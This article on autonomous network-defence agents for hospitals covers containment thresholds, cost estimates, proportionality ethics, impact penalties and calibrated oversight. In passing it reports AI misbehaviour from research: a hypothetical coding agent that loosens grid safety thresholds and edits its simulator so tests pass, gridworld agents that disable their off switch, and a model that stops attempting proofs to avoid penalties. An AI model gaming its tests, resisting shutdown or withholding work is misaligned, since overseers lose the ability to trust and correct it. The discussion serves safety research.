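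When only one defensive action is available, the best policy is to take it once the estimated probability of an intrusion reaches a fixed threshold. For any fixed plan, the expected reward is a straight-line function of that probability. The best achievable reward at each probability is the highest of these lines, so it forms a convex curve. The reward for acting immediately is one of the lines, and a straight line can touch a convex curve from below only along a single unbroken stretch, which is where acting immediately is best. That stretch includes a probability of 100%, because waiting during a certain intrusion only adds losses, so it runs from some threshold up to 100%.

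This makes the policy much easier to learn and audit, because training has to find only one number for each action. Hammar and Stadler used three actions in a fixed order: revoking user certificates, blocking suspicious addresses, and closing the gateway to everyone. With several actions, the proof needs an extra condition, roughly that higher alert counts are stronger evidence of an intrusion. Each later action then requires at least as strong a belief that an intrusion is happening as the one before, and closing the gateway requires the strongest evidence because it cuts off every client.

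In an emulated network of 31 components, the learned policies stopped nearly every intrusion and rarely acted before one had begun. They clearly outperformed a policy of acting on every alert. They did worse against the two stealthier attackers, whose alerts looked much like normal traffic.

The experiment favoured the defender in several ways. Hammar and Stadler trained a separate policy for each attacker, and the attackers followed fixed scripts. They also set a 1% chance of an intrusion starting at each step, or one every 50 minutes on average. In a hospital that faces a serious intrusion once a year, the defender would need far more evidence to believe as strongly that one was under way, and a stealthy attacker might finish before the defender acts. The threshold result doesn't depend on that rate. In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023), Hammar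 and Stadler let the attacker choose when to start and give up, and found that the attacker's best strategy also follows thresholds in the defender's belief.

Other models of waiting give similar results. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) compares waiting, defending and resetting a system under attack. Resetting is best when it causes little loss compared with a successful intrusion, defending is best when only defending causes little loss, and waiting is best when both cause large losses. Innocent employees may touch decoy files by accident, so *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) compares acting after two touches with acting after three. Acting after two was better only in scenarios where an attack caused ten times as much loss as disrupting an innocent employee.

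### Where the cost figures come from

Researchers have been comparing the costs of attacks and responses since at least 2002. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002) gave each type of attack a damage cost and a response cost, and proposed responding only when the damage cost was at least as high as the response cost. The last column below shows the D/L threshold that the paper's figures imply.

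| Attack | Damage cost | Response cost | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attack that gains full control of a machine | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Local user who gains full control | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Crashing a service | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| Quick scan for weaknesses | 2 | 5 | Never respond |

Lee and colleagues tested the idea on simulated military network traffic. Their cost-sensitive systems achieved 88–96% of the possible savings, compared with 71–79% for systems that responded to every attack they detected. The improvement came from ignoring scans, the only attacks in their table for which the cost of responding exceeded the cost of the damage.

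Lee and colleagues' decision rule has two weaknesses for an agent that acts alone. First, it leaves out p, so the system treats each detected attack as certain when deciding whether to respond. They did apply a penalty for disrupting legitimate users when they scored the results, but it played no part in the decision. Second, they scaled both D and L by the importance of the target, from 1 point for a Windows workstation to 5 for a firewall. The multiplier cancels out of D/L, so a firewall ends up with the same threshold as a workstation. The ward server has a higher threshold than the laptop only because its D is higher relative to its L.

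Working out D for a machine requires knowing what depends on it. Toth and Kruegel (2002), in *Evaluating the impact of automated intrusion response mechanisms*, criticised systems that looked up a fixed response for each type of attack, and modelled the network to estimate how a response to one part would affect the rest. *Combining Technical and Financial Impacts for Countermeasure Selection* (2014) ranks responses by how well they stop the attack and how much service they preserve for legitimate users. *REACT* (2024), a design for vehicles, distinguishes fixed costs from costs that the system recalculates from live data. Recalculation matters on a hospital ward because isolating a server during a shift handover may do much more harm than doing so an hour later.

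The figures are still mostly judgments. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) uses ratings from 1 to 5 that an outside party assigned to each type of host, and it assumes that restricting a host's connections does half as much damage as shutting down its application. *Survivor* (2019) uses labels such as "low" and "high", on the grounds that organisations lack accurate values for their assets. Lee and colleagues warned that attempts to quantify every factor usually give misleading results. They suggested deciding first which attacks to ignore and then choosing figures to match. This is a reasonable way to get consistent figures from experts, but those figures can't then serve as independent evidence that the experts' policy was right.

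Rough figures may be good enough, because the answer is often clear. If the laptop's D were 3 instead of 1, a 9% alert would still justify isolating it. The same alert would justify isolating the ward server only if the server's D were below 9. Precision matters mainly when the decision is close, and those are good cases to refer to a person.

Practice seems to lag behind this research. *SoK* (2026), a review of what influences incident response, reports that teams typically act on technical considerations and neglect the effect on operations. Some recent language-model planners have a similar gap. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) measures success by recovery time and leaves other measures to future work. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) also reports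 shorter recovery times. Its planner holds back when its proposed actions are inconsistent, and it tests them first, for example in a simulated copy of the network. But a plan that leads to a fast recovery can still take a hospital ward offline unnecessarily.

### Proportionality in ethics and law

An expected-cost calculation shows only whether an action reduces total harm. The ethics and law of defence require more. A person who pleads self-defence must generally show that the force was necessary and not out of proportion to the threat. When a government measure restricts someone's rights, courts in Germany and many other countries ask whether it can achieve its aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden. In war, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is "excessive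 in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

The rules on self-defence and war are well-developed standards for when it is acceptable to harm some people to protect others. They are useful even though they don't apply to a hospital that isolates its own server, which is not a use of force.

The expected-cost calculation can account for effectiveness by counting only the part of L that isolation would prevent. The D/L rule does not account for necessity, however, because it compares isolation only with doing nothing. Suppose the agent could instead revoke the credential that the intruder is using, which would do 5 units of damage and prevent 80 of the 100 units of loss. Revoking it is better than doing nothing when p is above about 6%, so the 9% alert justifies it. Isolating the server would prevent only 20 more units of loss and do 55 more units of damage, so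 it is not worthwhile even when the attack is certain. If revoking the credential prevented only 30 units of loss, isolation would be the best choice when p is above about 79%.

An agent should compare every action available to it, including very narrow ones, which can be effective. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) describes a system that traces the links between programs and files along which an attack moved, then blocks up to 30 of them and leaves other activity alone. In a test on recorded attacks, about 98% of the links it chose were correct.

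Even when an agent compares every action, choosing the one with the lowest expected cost differs from applying a strict legal test of necessity. The legal test rules out a harmful measure only if a milder one works equally well. Minimising expected cost can also lead the agent to choose a milder measure that works slightly less well, which seems right for a hospital.

Ethicists' deeper objection to expected cost concerns bystanders. In *Killing in War* (2009), the philosopher Jeff McMahan distinguishes harm to people who are responsible for a threat from harm to people who are not. Isolating a server barely hurts the intruder, and almost all the damage falls on staff and patients who did nothing wrong. Many philosophers think that causing such harm needs a stronger justification than failing to prevent it. An agent could reflect this by giving extra weight to the damage its own actions cause.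 The medical formula of Djulbegovic and colleagues already includes a similar weight, for patients who weigh the harms of treatment differently from those of the disease. A weight of 1.5 would raise the ward server's threshold from 60% to 90%, and with a weight of 2 the agent would never isolate it.

The objection to giving extra weight to harm the agent causes is that losing records is just as bad for a patient when an attacker is responsible. Whether the extra weight is justified depends largely on whom the isolation protects. If the attack would harm the same patients, isolating the ward server resembles surgery, which doctors justify by comparing its risks and benefits for the patient, and extra weight seems wrong. If isolating the server mainly protects the billing department, the patients are harmed for someone else's benefit, and the case for extra weight is much stronger.

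Adding up small harms raises a related problem. Suppose an attack would certainly cause each of 100 office workers one unit of inconvenience, and stopping it requires isolating the ward server. The expected-cost rule favours isolation, since 100 is more than 60. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) describes a technician in severe pain under fallen equipment at a television station. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast. Scanlon argues that they should do so no matter how many people are watching. By the same reasoning, no number of inconvenienced office workers would justify endangering a patient.

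The same worry applies to money. Suppose an attack on the hospital would cause 100 units of loss, 30 in repair bills and lost income and 70 in harm to patients, while isolation would cause 60 units of damage, all to patients. Counting everything gives a threshold of 60/100, or 60%, while counting only harm to patients gives 60/70, or about 86%. Defenders of the single scale correctly reply that money matters to patients too, because a hospital that pays for repairs has less to spend on nurses, but this effect is indirect and hard to predict. The law of war excludes such speculative benefits by counting only a "concrete and direct" advantage, and a hospital could do the same.

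An absolute ban on trading patients' safety for money would be unworkable. Even ordinary login rules may slow urgent care slightly, and a hospital that could never accept that risk could hardly protect its payroll. Any limit should therefore apply only above a certain level of risk to patients, which someone has to choose. *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) treats system availability, the likelihood of a successful attack and the likelihood of severe impact as separate objectives instead of adding them together. This makes the trade-offs visible, but a person or a rule must still choose between plans that are better on different objectives.

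Critics of proportionality can fairly say that a programmer cannot implement a word like "excessive". Expected cost is more precise, but much of that precision comes from judgments that someone made when setting D and L. A workable design could use both, with fixed limits on what the agent may do and expected cost as its basis for choosing among the permitted actions. Kott proposes such a limit for military agents, whose rules of engagement would permit destructive actions only on the computer where the agent runs. A hospital might forbid the agent to isolate any machine currently supporting a patient unless the attack itself threatens patients.

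## Can an agent be penalised for side effects nobody listed?

An agent can be penalised for side effects nobody listed, but only up to a point. In small simulated worlds, agents that lose reward for changing their surroundings avoid damage that no designer described. This approach is poorly suited to network defence because the penalties usually treat doing nothing as harmless, and during an attack doing nothing may be the most destructive option. A method from 2026 can set the strength of such a penalty automatically, but it needs a fallback action that is always safe, and a defender may not have one.

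### Why lists of harms are incomplete

An agent that follows the D/L rule will ignore any harm that nobody listed. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) produced this failure deliberately in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*. They added a database server, a front-end server and an authentication server to the second CAGE challenge's simulated network, and left all three out of the reward. The trained agent scored well by protecting the machines that counted towards the reward, but the three servers fared about as badly as they did under an agent that only watched.

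Accounting for the missing harm in the reward helped, but only on a small network. When the agent received a bonus for protecting the servers, it chose protective actions on about 91% of steps in a network of 16 hosts. That share fell towards zero in the largest networks, which had up to 61 hosts. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus became too diluted for the agent to learn from.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a more general argument. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can fix any one such failure once it is found, but there are too many possible failures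 to find them all in advance. They prove that a safe reward function for a sufficiently capable agent would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what people want. The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes, gives no information about the others. That is too pessimistic for a hospital network, where most ways of harming a ward involve clinicians losing access to something.

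Designers can still penalise the harms they know about. For example, *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts reward when an agent isolates an uncompromised host. An impact penalty is meant to cover the harms designers haven't listed, by subtracting reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world, whatever the change is.

### Low impact as a goal

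Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, were thinking about very powerful AI systems. A system told to filter spam could succeed by shutting down the internet, and adding exceptions one at a time would never cover everything it might do. They proposed giving the system the objective

U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R measures the system's impact and μ sets how much impact matters. They capped u so that no success at the task could pay for an unlimited impact.

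Measuring a system's impact requires a baseline, and Armstrong and Levinstein chose the world in which nobody had ever switched the system on. Any action physically changes the world, if only by moving some atoms, so they suggested describing the world by millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty R would be the largest difference that switching on the system makes to the probability of any combination of readings. Seizing power would change many of these readings, while filtering a few emails would change hardly any.

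They also saw that a low-impact requirement can block a large effect that people want. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, a low-impact system won't aim the laser that deflects it. Their workaround was to have two systems calculate one coordinate each, with each assuming the other is switched off. This fails if the systems can see each other working, as two agents on the same network probably could. The proposal was a framework rather than a working program, and Naiff and Goel's *Low-impact agency* still described low impact as hard to formalise in 2023.

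### Two measures of impact

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by the options an agent destroys. The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), is 1 if the agent is already there and shrinks with the number of steps the journey takes. It is 0 if the agent can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability compared with a baseline state b:

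penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0)

Here x is the current state, and the sum runs over all N possible states y.

Suppose a network has three hosts, each of which can be running, isolated or wiped, giving 27 possible states, and nobody can restore a wiped host. If the penalty depends on which states the agent can still reach, and not on how long reaching them takes, isolating a host incurs no penalty because the agent can reconnect it. Wiping one host puts 18 of the 27 states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.67. Wiping a second raises the penalty to 0.89. An earlier kind of measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so it gave the maximum penalty of 1 for the first wipe and added nothing for the second.

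Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them. Let Q_i(s, a) be the total reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

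penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

The weight λ has the same role as μ. AUP assumes that goals overlap. Broken factory equipment makes it harder to produce many kinds of product, probably including the one the designers really wanted. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if it isn't on the list.

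### The gridworld tests

Both groups tested their measures in gridworlds, tiny simulations in which an agent moves between squares. These tests were proofs of concept. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, so it is impractical to compute for anything much larger.

The tests separated the measure of impact from the choice of baseline. There are three common baselines:

- the starting state, meaning the world as it was when the agent began;
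- inaction, meaning the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted;
- stepwise inaction, meaning the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

In Krakovna and colleagues' Sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Agents that used the starting-state baseline with relative reachability or auxiliary goals took the dish off the belt, because the starting state would be gone once the customer ate it. In the Vase test, the agent was rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With the inaction baseline, many agents collected the reward and then put the vase back, because it would have broken if they had never acted, a behaviour called offsetting. The stepwise inaction baseline avoided both problems.

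Turner and colleagues ran five tests. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding one side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase without putting it back.

| Agent | Baseline | What it penalises | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | None | Nothing | Crate, person, off switch |
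| Relative reachability | Inaction | Losses | Off switch, vase |
| AUP | Stepwise inaction | All change | None |
| AUP variant | Starting state | All change | Off switch, pallet |
| AUP variant | Inaction | All change | Vase |
| AUP variant | Stepwise inaction | Losses | Off switch |

The full version of AUP used a perfect model of the world to look several steps ahead. A version without the model failed the off-switch test because it couldn't predict the delayed effect of disabling the switch. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass every test too if it used their baseline and penalised all change, so the table is stronger evidence about those two choices than about which measure is better.

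Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random. Surprisingly, five were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate test. But a gridworld has few objects, so almost any goal depends on the crate. A random goal for a hospital network might have nothing to do with whether nurses can read patient records.

### The penalty on a network of three hosts

AUP can be worked through by hand for a small network with an office laptop, a ward server and a billing server. The agent has one auxiliary goal per host, which is to keep that host available. A host earns 1 point for each step it is available, and each future step counts 10% less than the one before. A host that is always available is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

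If the agent isolates the ward server, it loses this step's point but could reconnect the server on the next step, so the server is worth 9. If it wipes the server and no backup exists, the server is worth 0. The scale is 30, the total value of all three hosts when the agent does nothing.

| Action | Value of the ward server | Change | Penalty / scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Isolate the ward server | 9 | 1 | 0.03 |
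| Wipe the ward server | 0 | 10 | 0.33 |

The agent ranks wiping a server as worse than isolating it because a wiped server can't be brought back. This ranking is sensible, and nobody had to specify it.

The size of the penalty for isolation is less sensible. An isolation that lasts a week gets the same penalty as one that lasts a minute, although the ward's losses grow for as long as the server is off the network. This is because AUP measures what the agent could still achieve, including by reconnecting the server immediately, whether or not it does. Once the server is isolated, leaving it isolated is the same as doing nothing and adds no penalty.

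Isolating the laptop also incurs a penalty of 0.03, the same as isolating the ward server. Designers could correct this by adding goals that depend on the ward server, such as reading records, dispensing drugs and viewing scans. With these three extra goals the scale is 60, and the penalty is 4/60 for isolating the ward server and 1/60 for isolating the laptop. The real ratio in the earlier example was 60 to 1. To match it, designers would have to add dozens more goals or weight the existing ones, and either would require them to specify what matters after all.

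Listing the services to protect is easier than listing harms, because hospitals know which services they provide much better than they know all the ways a security tool could break them. An agent that can pursue drug dispensing as a goal is penalised for any action that interferes with it, including actions the designers never thought of.

### When doing nothing is the disaster

Now suppose ransomware is running on the laptop and will permanently encrypt all three hosts at the end of this step unless the agent isolates the laptop. If the agent does nothing, each host is available for one more step and worth 1 point. If it isolates the laptop, the laptop is lost at once and worth 0, but the two servers are each worth 10.

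The changes are 1 for the laptop and 9 for each server, or 19 in total. The scale falls to 3 because almost nothing would be left to preserve if the agent did nothing. The penalty for stopping the attack is therefore 19/3, or about 6.3, roughly 190 times the penalty for needlessly isolating a healthy laptop. Keeping the scale at its quiet-day value of 30 would reduce the penalty to 0.63, still 19 times that for isolating the healthy laptop. With Turner and colleagues' default weight of 0.67 and a scale of 3, the agent would let the ransomware run unless stopping it earned more than 4.2 points of task reward. Their gridworld agents earned 1 point for completing a task.

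This is the asteroid problem again, and it is the normal case for a defender, because the better the agent does its job, the further the outcome is from what would have happened without it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a related problem with agents that control something continuously. If an agent is driving a car on a motorway, doing nothing means a crash, so comparing its actions with doing nothing doesn't show whether they are safe. Marklund and colleagues' energy grid keeps its value if the coding agent does nothing, but only because people are already running it and nobody is attacking it.

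The starting-state baseline seems to suit ransomware better, because stopping the attack keeps the network closer to how it was before. Blocking a change, which was interference in the Sushi test, is the agent's job here. But the agent can't tell from the baseline alone which changes are hostile, so it would also have a reason to resist software updates, new accounts and the retirement of machines.

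An intruder may also be in the network before the agent is installed. An agent installed during the eight weeks that attackers spent inside Ireland's health service would have treated their foothold as part of the network's normal state and been penalised for removing it.

The starting-state baseline also penalises the agent for what the attacker does. A penalty the agent can't avoid doesn't change its choices by itself, but it can leave further damage unpenalised. Under the older all-or-nothing measure, once an attacker has permanently destroyed one file, the starting state can't be restored and the penalty is at its maximum, so the agent can wipe every server without increasing the penalty. Relative reachability reduces this problem because it still counts each additional loss.

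A defender needs to compare the network with how it would be if there were no intruder and the agent did nothing. Stopping an attack would then bring the network closer to this baseline, and a false containment would take it further away. But computing the baseline requires knowing which changes the intruder made, and the agent is uncertain about that. It could average over the possibilities, using its estimated probability of an attack, but that would be much the same calculation as the expected-cost rule.

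Another option is to compare the agent with a competent person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy in which the reference point is the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. Kosoy uses this to judge performance, but a hospital could also penalise its agent according to how far it departs from what the on-call analyst would probably have done. The penalty would be small for routine containment and large for drastic or eccentric actions, but it would also discourage the agent from improving on the analyst.

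### All change, or only losses?

AUP penalises improvements as well as losses, so 18 of the 19 penalty points for stopping the ransomware came from rescuing the two servers. If AUP counted only losses, the penalty would be the 1 point for the laptop.

Turner and colleagues penalised gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, because a penalty on losses alone does not discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown leaves the agent better able to pursue those goals, which counts as a gain. In their tests, an agent using the losses-only version of AUP disabled its off switch. Krakovna and colleagues found the same with the inaction baseline, but warned that penalising all change can stop an agent from making improvements people want.

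For a defensive agent, penalising only losses seems better than also penalising improvements. A penalty on improvements would apply to nearly everything the agent is meant to do, and administrators can protect their ability to shut it down in other ways, such as keeping the controls on a system it can't reach. Outside security, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) likewise penalises only negative changes, comparing each action with stepwise inaction.

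The choice of baseline also affects whether the agent cleans up after itself. Lindner and colleagues distinguish harmful offsetting, such as putting the vase back on the belt, from useful offsetting. In an example they take from later work by Krakovna, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not remove the penalty.

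Reconnecting an isolated server is the equivalent in network defence. Under AUP, isolating the ward server incurs a penalty of 1/30. Reconnecting it restores 1 point of value, but AUP counts that as a change too and adds a penalty of 1/29. Unless the task reward includes something for availability, the agent does better by leaving the ward cut off. If the penalty counts only losses, reconnecting incurs no penalty, but the agent still gains nothing by it. With the full inaction baseline, the agent has a reason to reconnect a server after a false alarm, because the network would have been fine if the agent had done nothing. After a real attack, the same baseline gives it a reason to let the ransomware finish. Lindner and colleagues concluded that no existing baseline allowed useful offsetting while preventing harmful offsetting.

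They also point out that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is bad. A chemical plant that minimises the mass of its waste may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Similarly, an agent that minimises the number of machines it affects would isolate one ward server rather than ten spare laptops.

### Setting the weight by hand

The weight λ must be high enough for the penalty to change the agent's behaviour, but low enough that the agent still acts. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal ended the episode and so reduced every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty divided by the scale was then exactly 1, so the adjusted reward for finishing was 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finished.

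Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had already objected that the useful range might be very narrow. A designer could lower the weight a million times without effect, and the next reduction could turn an inactive agent into a dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues make the same objection to any fixed step size. In a simulator the designer can go back and try a smaller step, so the problem is most serious when the designer tunes the agent on a live network, or when the live network differs from the simulated one.

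Experiments with language models show that a penalty can reduce harm but can also make a model do less. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that could do each other favours, some of which risked harming an absent team. Penalising that harm reduced the share of risky favours that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of all favours that the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. *RLVP* (2026) trained a model to prove theorems by penalising errors, without rewarding anything. In all three training runs, the model stopped attempting proofs, since that was the easiest way to avoid errors.

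Designers can avoid choosing a weight for the penalty by ranking objectives. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks an AUP-style penalty above the agent's ordinary task, so the agent pursues the task only as far as the higher objectives allow. That may suit an office assistant, but a defensive agent whose baseline is doing nothing would always incur the smallest penalty by letting the attack continue, and no amount of prevented damage could justify a larger one.

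A fixed weight also can't adapt to changing conditions. Mujtaba and colleagues tried a simple adaptive rule. Their agent followed its ordinary policy until an attacker hit one of the three neglected servers, then switched to protecting them. This kept working as the network grew, but the agent reacted only after damage had begun, so they recommend that it switch at early signs of compromise.

### Calibrating the weight from mistakes

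Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the agent's record set the weight. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, replaces auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be anything that gives an action a score, including small language models. This makes it usable outside gridworlds. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a cautious fallback action a₀:

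Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

The agent scores each action by its own estimate of usefulness, U(s, a), and picks the one with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a). Someone then observes the loss ℓ, a number from 0 (no harm) to 1, and the method updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the average loss people are willing to accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. The weight stays level on average when one action in twenty is harmful, which is the target rate.

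The guarantee follows from adding up these updates. After n decisions, the weight has changed by η times the difference between the total loss and αn. The average loss therefore equals α plus the change in the weight divided by ηn. The weight can't keep rising, because above some level λ̄ the agent always chooses the fallback action, which by assumption causes no loss, and the weight starts to fall again. If λ₀ is the starting weight,

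average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. That is valuable in security because attackers change their behaviour, and statistical guarantees usually assume that the future resembles the past. The technique is one of the conformal methods, which adjust a system's caution so that its error rate meets a chosen target.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each with a different ethical concern, such as honesty or fairness. They ran each setting ten times, for 100 steps per run.

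| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

The violation rates came close to their targets. At a target of 15%, restraint did not reduce the reward in the first game and reduced it by about a fifth in the second. The test favoured the method in one respect. Sonnet 4.5 also judged which actions were violations, and the fallback was whichever action it judged least bad, so there was always a safe choice and every loss was visible immediately.

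A separate gridworld test compared the calibrated agent with an AUP agent that used a fixed weight, in an environment that alternated between dangerous and safe seasons. The two had nearly equal rates of harm (22.9% and 22.5%), but the calibrated agent earned a reward of 70 against 62, and its rate of harm varied much less between runs. The fixed-weight agent was too cautious in the safe season. Risk on a network also changes over time, for example in the days after staff discover an intruder.

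### Does calibration suit a defender?

The guarantee covers an average over many decisions. If λ̄ is 1, the weight starts at 0 and η is 0.1, the bound for a 5% target is 5% plus 11/n. This bound rules out nothing for the first eleven decisions. It allows an average loss of 16% after 100 decisions and about 6% after 1,000. An agent that handles dozens of minor alerts a day would reach 1,000 decisions in weeks, but one that guards a single critical server might never reach that many.

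A low average loss can also include serious mistakes. Suppose that wrongly isolating the ward server counts as a loss of 0.6 and the target average is 0.01. Over 1,000 decisions, losses can then total 10, which allows 16 wrongful isolations if little else goes wrong. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and should be used alongside checks on individual actions. A hospital could use it for laptops and ordinary accounts, and set fixed limits for machines that support patients.

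Someone also has to observe the losses, and investigators may need days to establish whether an isolated host was compromised. Overman and Bayati show that a delay of up to D decisions adds D/n to the bound. If findings can arrive 200 decisions late, the bound after 1,000 decisions rises from about 6% to 26%. Unreported losses are worse, because the method counts them as successes. With the settings above, 200 decisions without a reported loss would lower the weight from 1 to 0. If staff kept quiet about losses, as some hospital staff said they had been encouraged to do, the agent would therefore become bolder.

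The hardest requirement to meet is the harmless fallback. If the loss counts only false containments, doing nothing is harmless by definition and the guarantee holds, but an agent that never responds to an attack meets the target perfectly. If the loss includes damage from attacks, doing nothing is no longer harmless and the proof fails. The updates may then make things worse, because each step of an unstopped attack causes a loss, which raises the weight and pushes the agent further towards doing nothing.

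A defender could choose a different fallback, such as revoking a suspicious credential or restricting a server to the connections its ward needs. Overman and Bayati found that four ways of choosing the fallback all kept the rate of harm within about one percentage point of a 10% target. But they used a programming test in which at least two of the three options were always harmless. During an attack on the ward server, even the mildest option may do some harm.

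The penalty has the same problem with improvements as AUP. If the overseers score the fallback of doing nothing at 2 during an attack and isolating the infected laptop at 9, the 7-point difference counts against isolation. Penalising only scores below the fallback's would fix this. It should also preserve a version of the guarantee, since one of Overman and Bayati's proofs requires only that every harmful action carries a minimum penalty. The overseers would then have to recognise each harmful containment as worse than the fallback, which they can do only if they know what the machine is for.

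## Which defensive actions can be undone?

Administrators can lift most containment measures within minutes, but lifting them does not undo any harm they have already done. If an agent takes a hospital ward's server offline, for example, a patient may miss a dose before the server is restored. A defensive agent should still usually prefer reversible actions, because it can then act on weaker evidence and correct its mistakes. This advantage disappears if nobody checks the action soon afterwards. Waiting can also cause permanent harm, because an attacker may copy patient records in the meantime.

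### Restoration, compensation and permanent loss

Some defensive actions can be reversed exactly, some can only be compensated for, and some are permanent. Deleting a firewall rule that the agent added restores the earlier rules exactly. Compensation leads to a different state that people accept instead, as when nurses copy paper notes into the records system after an outage. If the agent deletes the only copy of a file, the file cannot be recovered.

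Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, whoever acted must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. The second condition is easy to overlook in network defence, where an agent may have permission to disable an account but not to enable it again. The third rarely holds for a busy hospital server, because an ambulance service may divert patients within minutes of an outage.

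One action can have all three kinds of effect. After an agent isolates the ward server, lifting the isolation restores the connection exactly, and staff can compensate for the missing entries, but nobody can undo an hour's delay in treatment. This may be why designers disagree about how to classify isolation. *SecODD* gives it as an example of an action that staff can reverse within minutes, and treats revoking credentials as more serious. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) classes ending a login session as reversible but puts disconnecting a host among the irreversible actions that need a person's approval. The reversible label suits isolating an office laptop, while isolating a ward server belongs with the irreversible actions.

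### What each action leaves behind

The times below are rough estimates for an organisation with staff on call and working backups.

| Action | Who undoes it, and how | Time needed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a host | An operator releases it, or the isolation expires | Minutes | Delayed or missed treatment, interrupted transactions |
| Killing a process | An administrator restarts the program | Seconds to minutes | Loss of unsaved work and of evidence in memory |
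| Revoking a token | The identity team issues a new one and installs it wherever the old one was in use | Minutes for the token, hours for dependent services | Failed jobs, and services that need separate repair |
| Disabling an account | The help desk confirms who the owner is and restores access | Minutes to a day | Work the owner could not do |
| Blocking a domain | An administrator deletes the rule | Minutes | Messages and orders that failed in the meantime |
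| Wiping a disk | An administrator reinstalls from a clean backup | Hours to days, or never without a backup | Loss of evidence and of all work since the backup |

Even lifting an isolation can fail. Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* describes this problem in laptops that send all their traffic through a company VPN, an encrypted link to the office network. Isolation cuts the laptop off from the Defender service that would tell it to reconnect, a problem Microsoft also warns about. If disconnecting the VPN and rebooting don't help, someone has to run a release script. Each script works only on the machine it was made for, so this becomes a serious problem when a thousand laptops are stuck.

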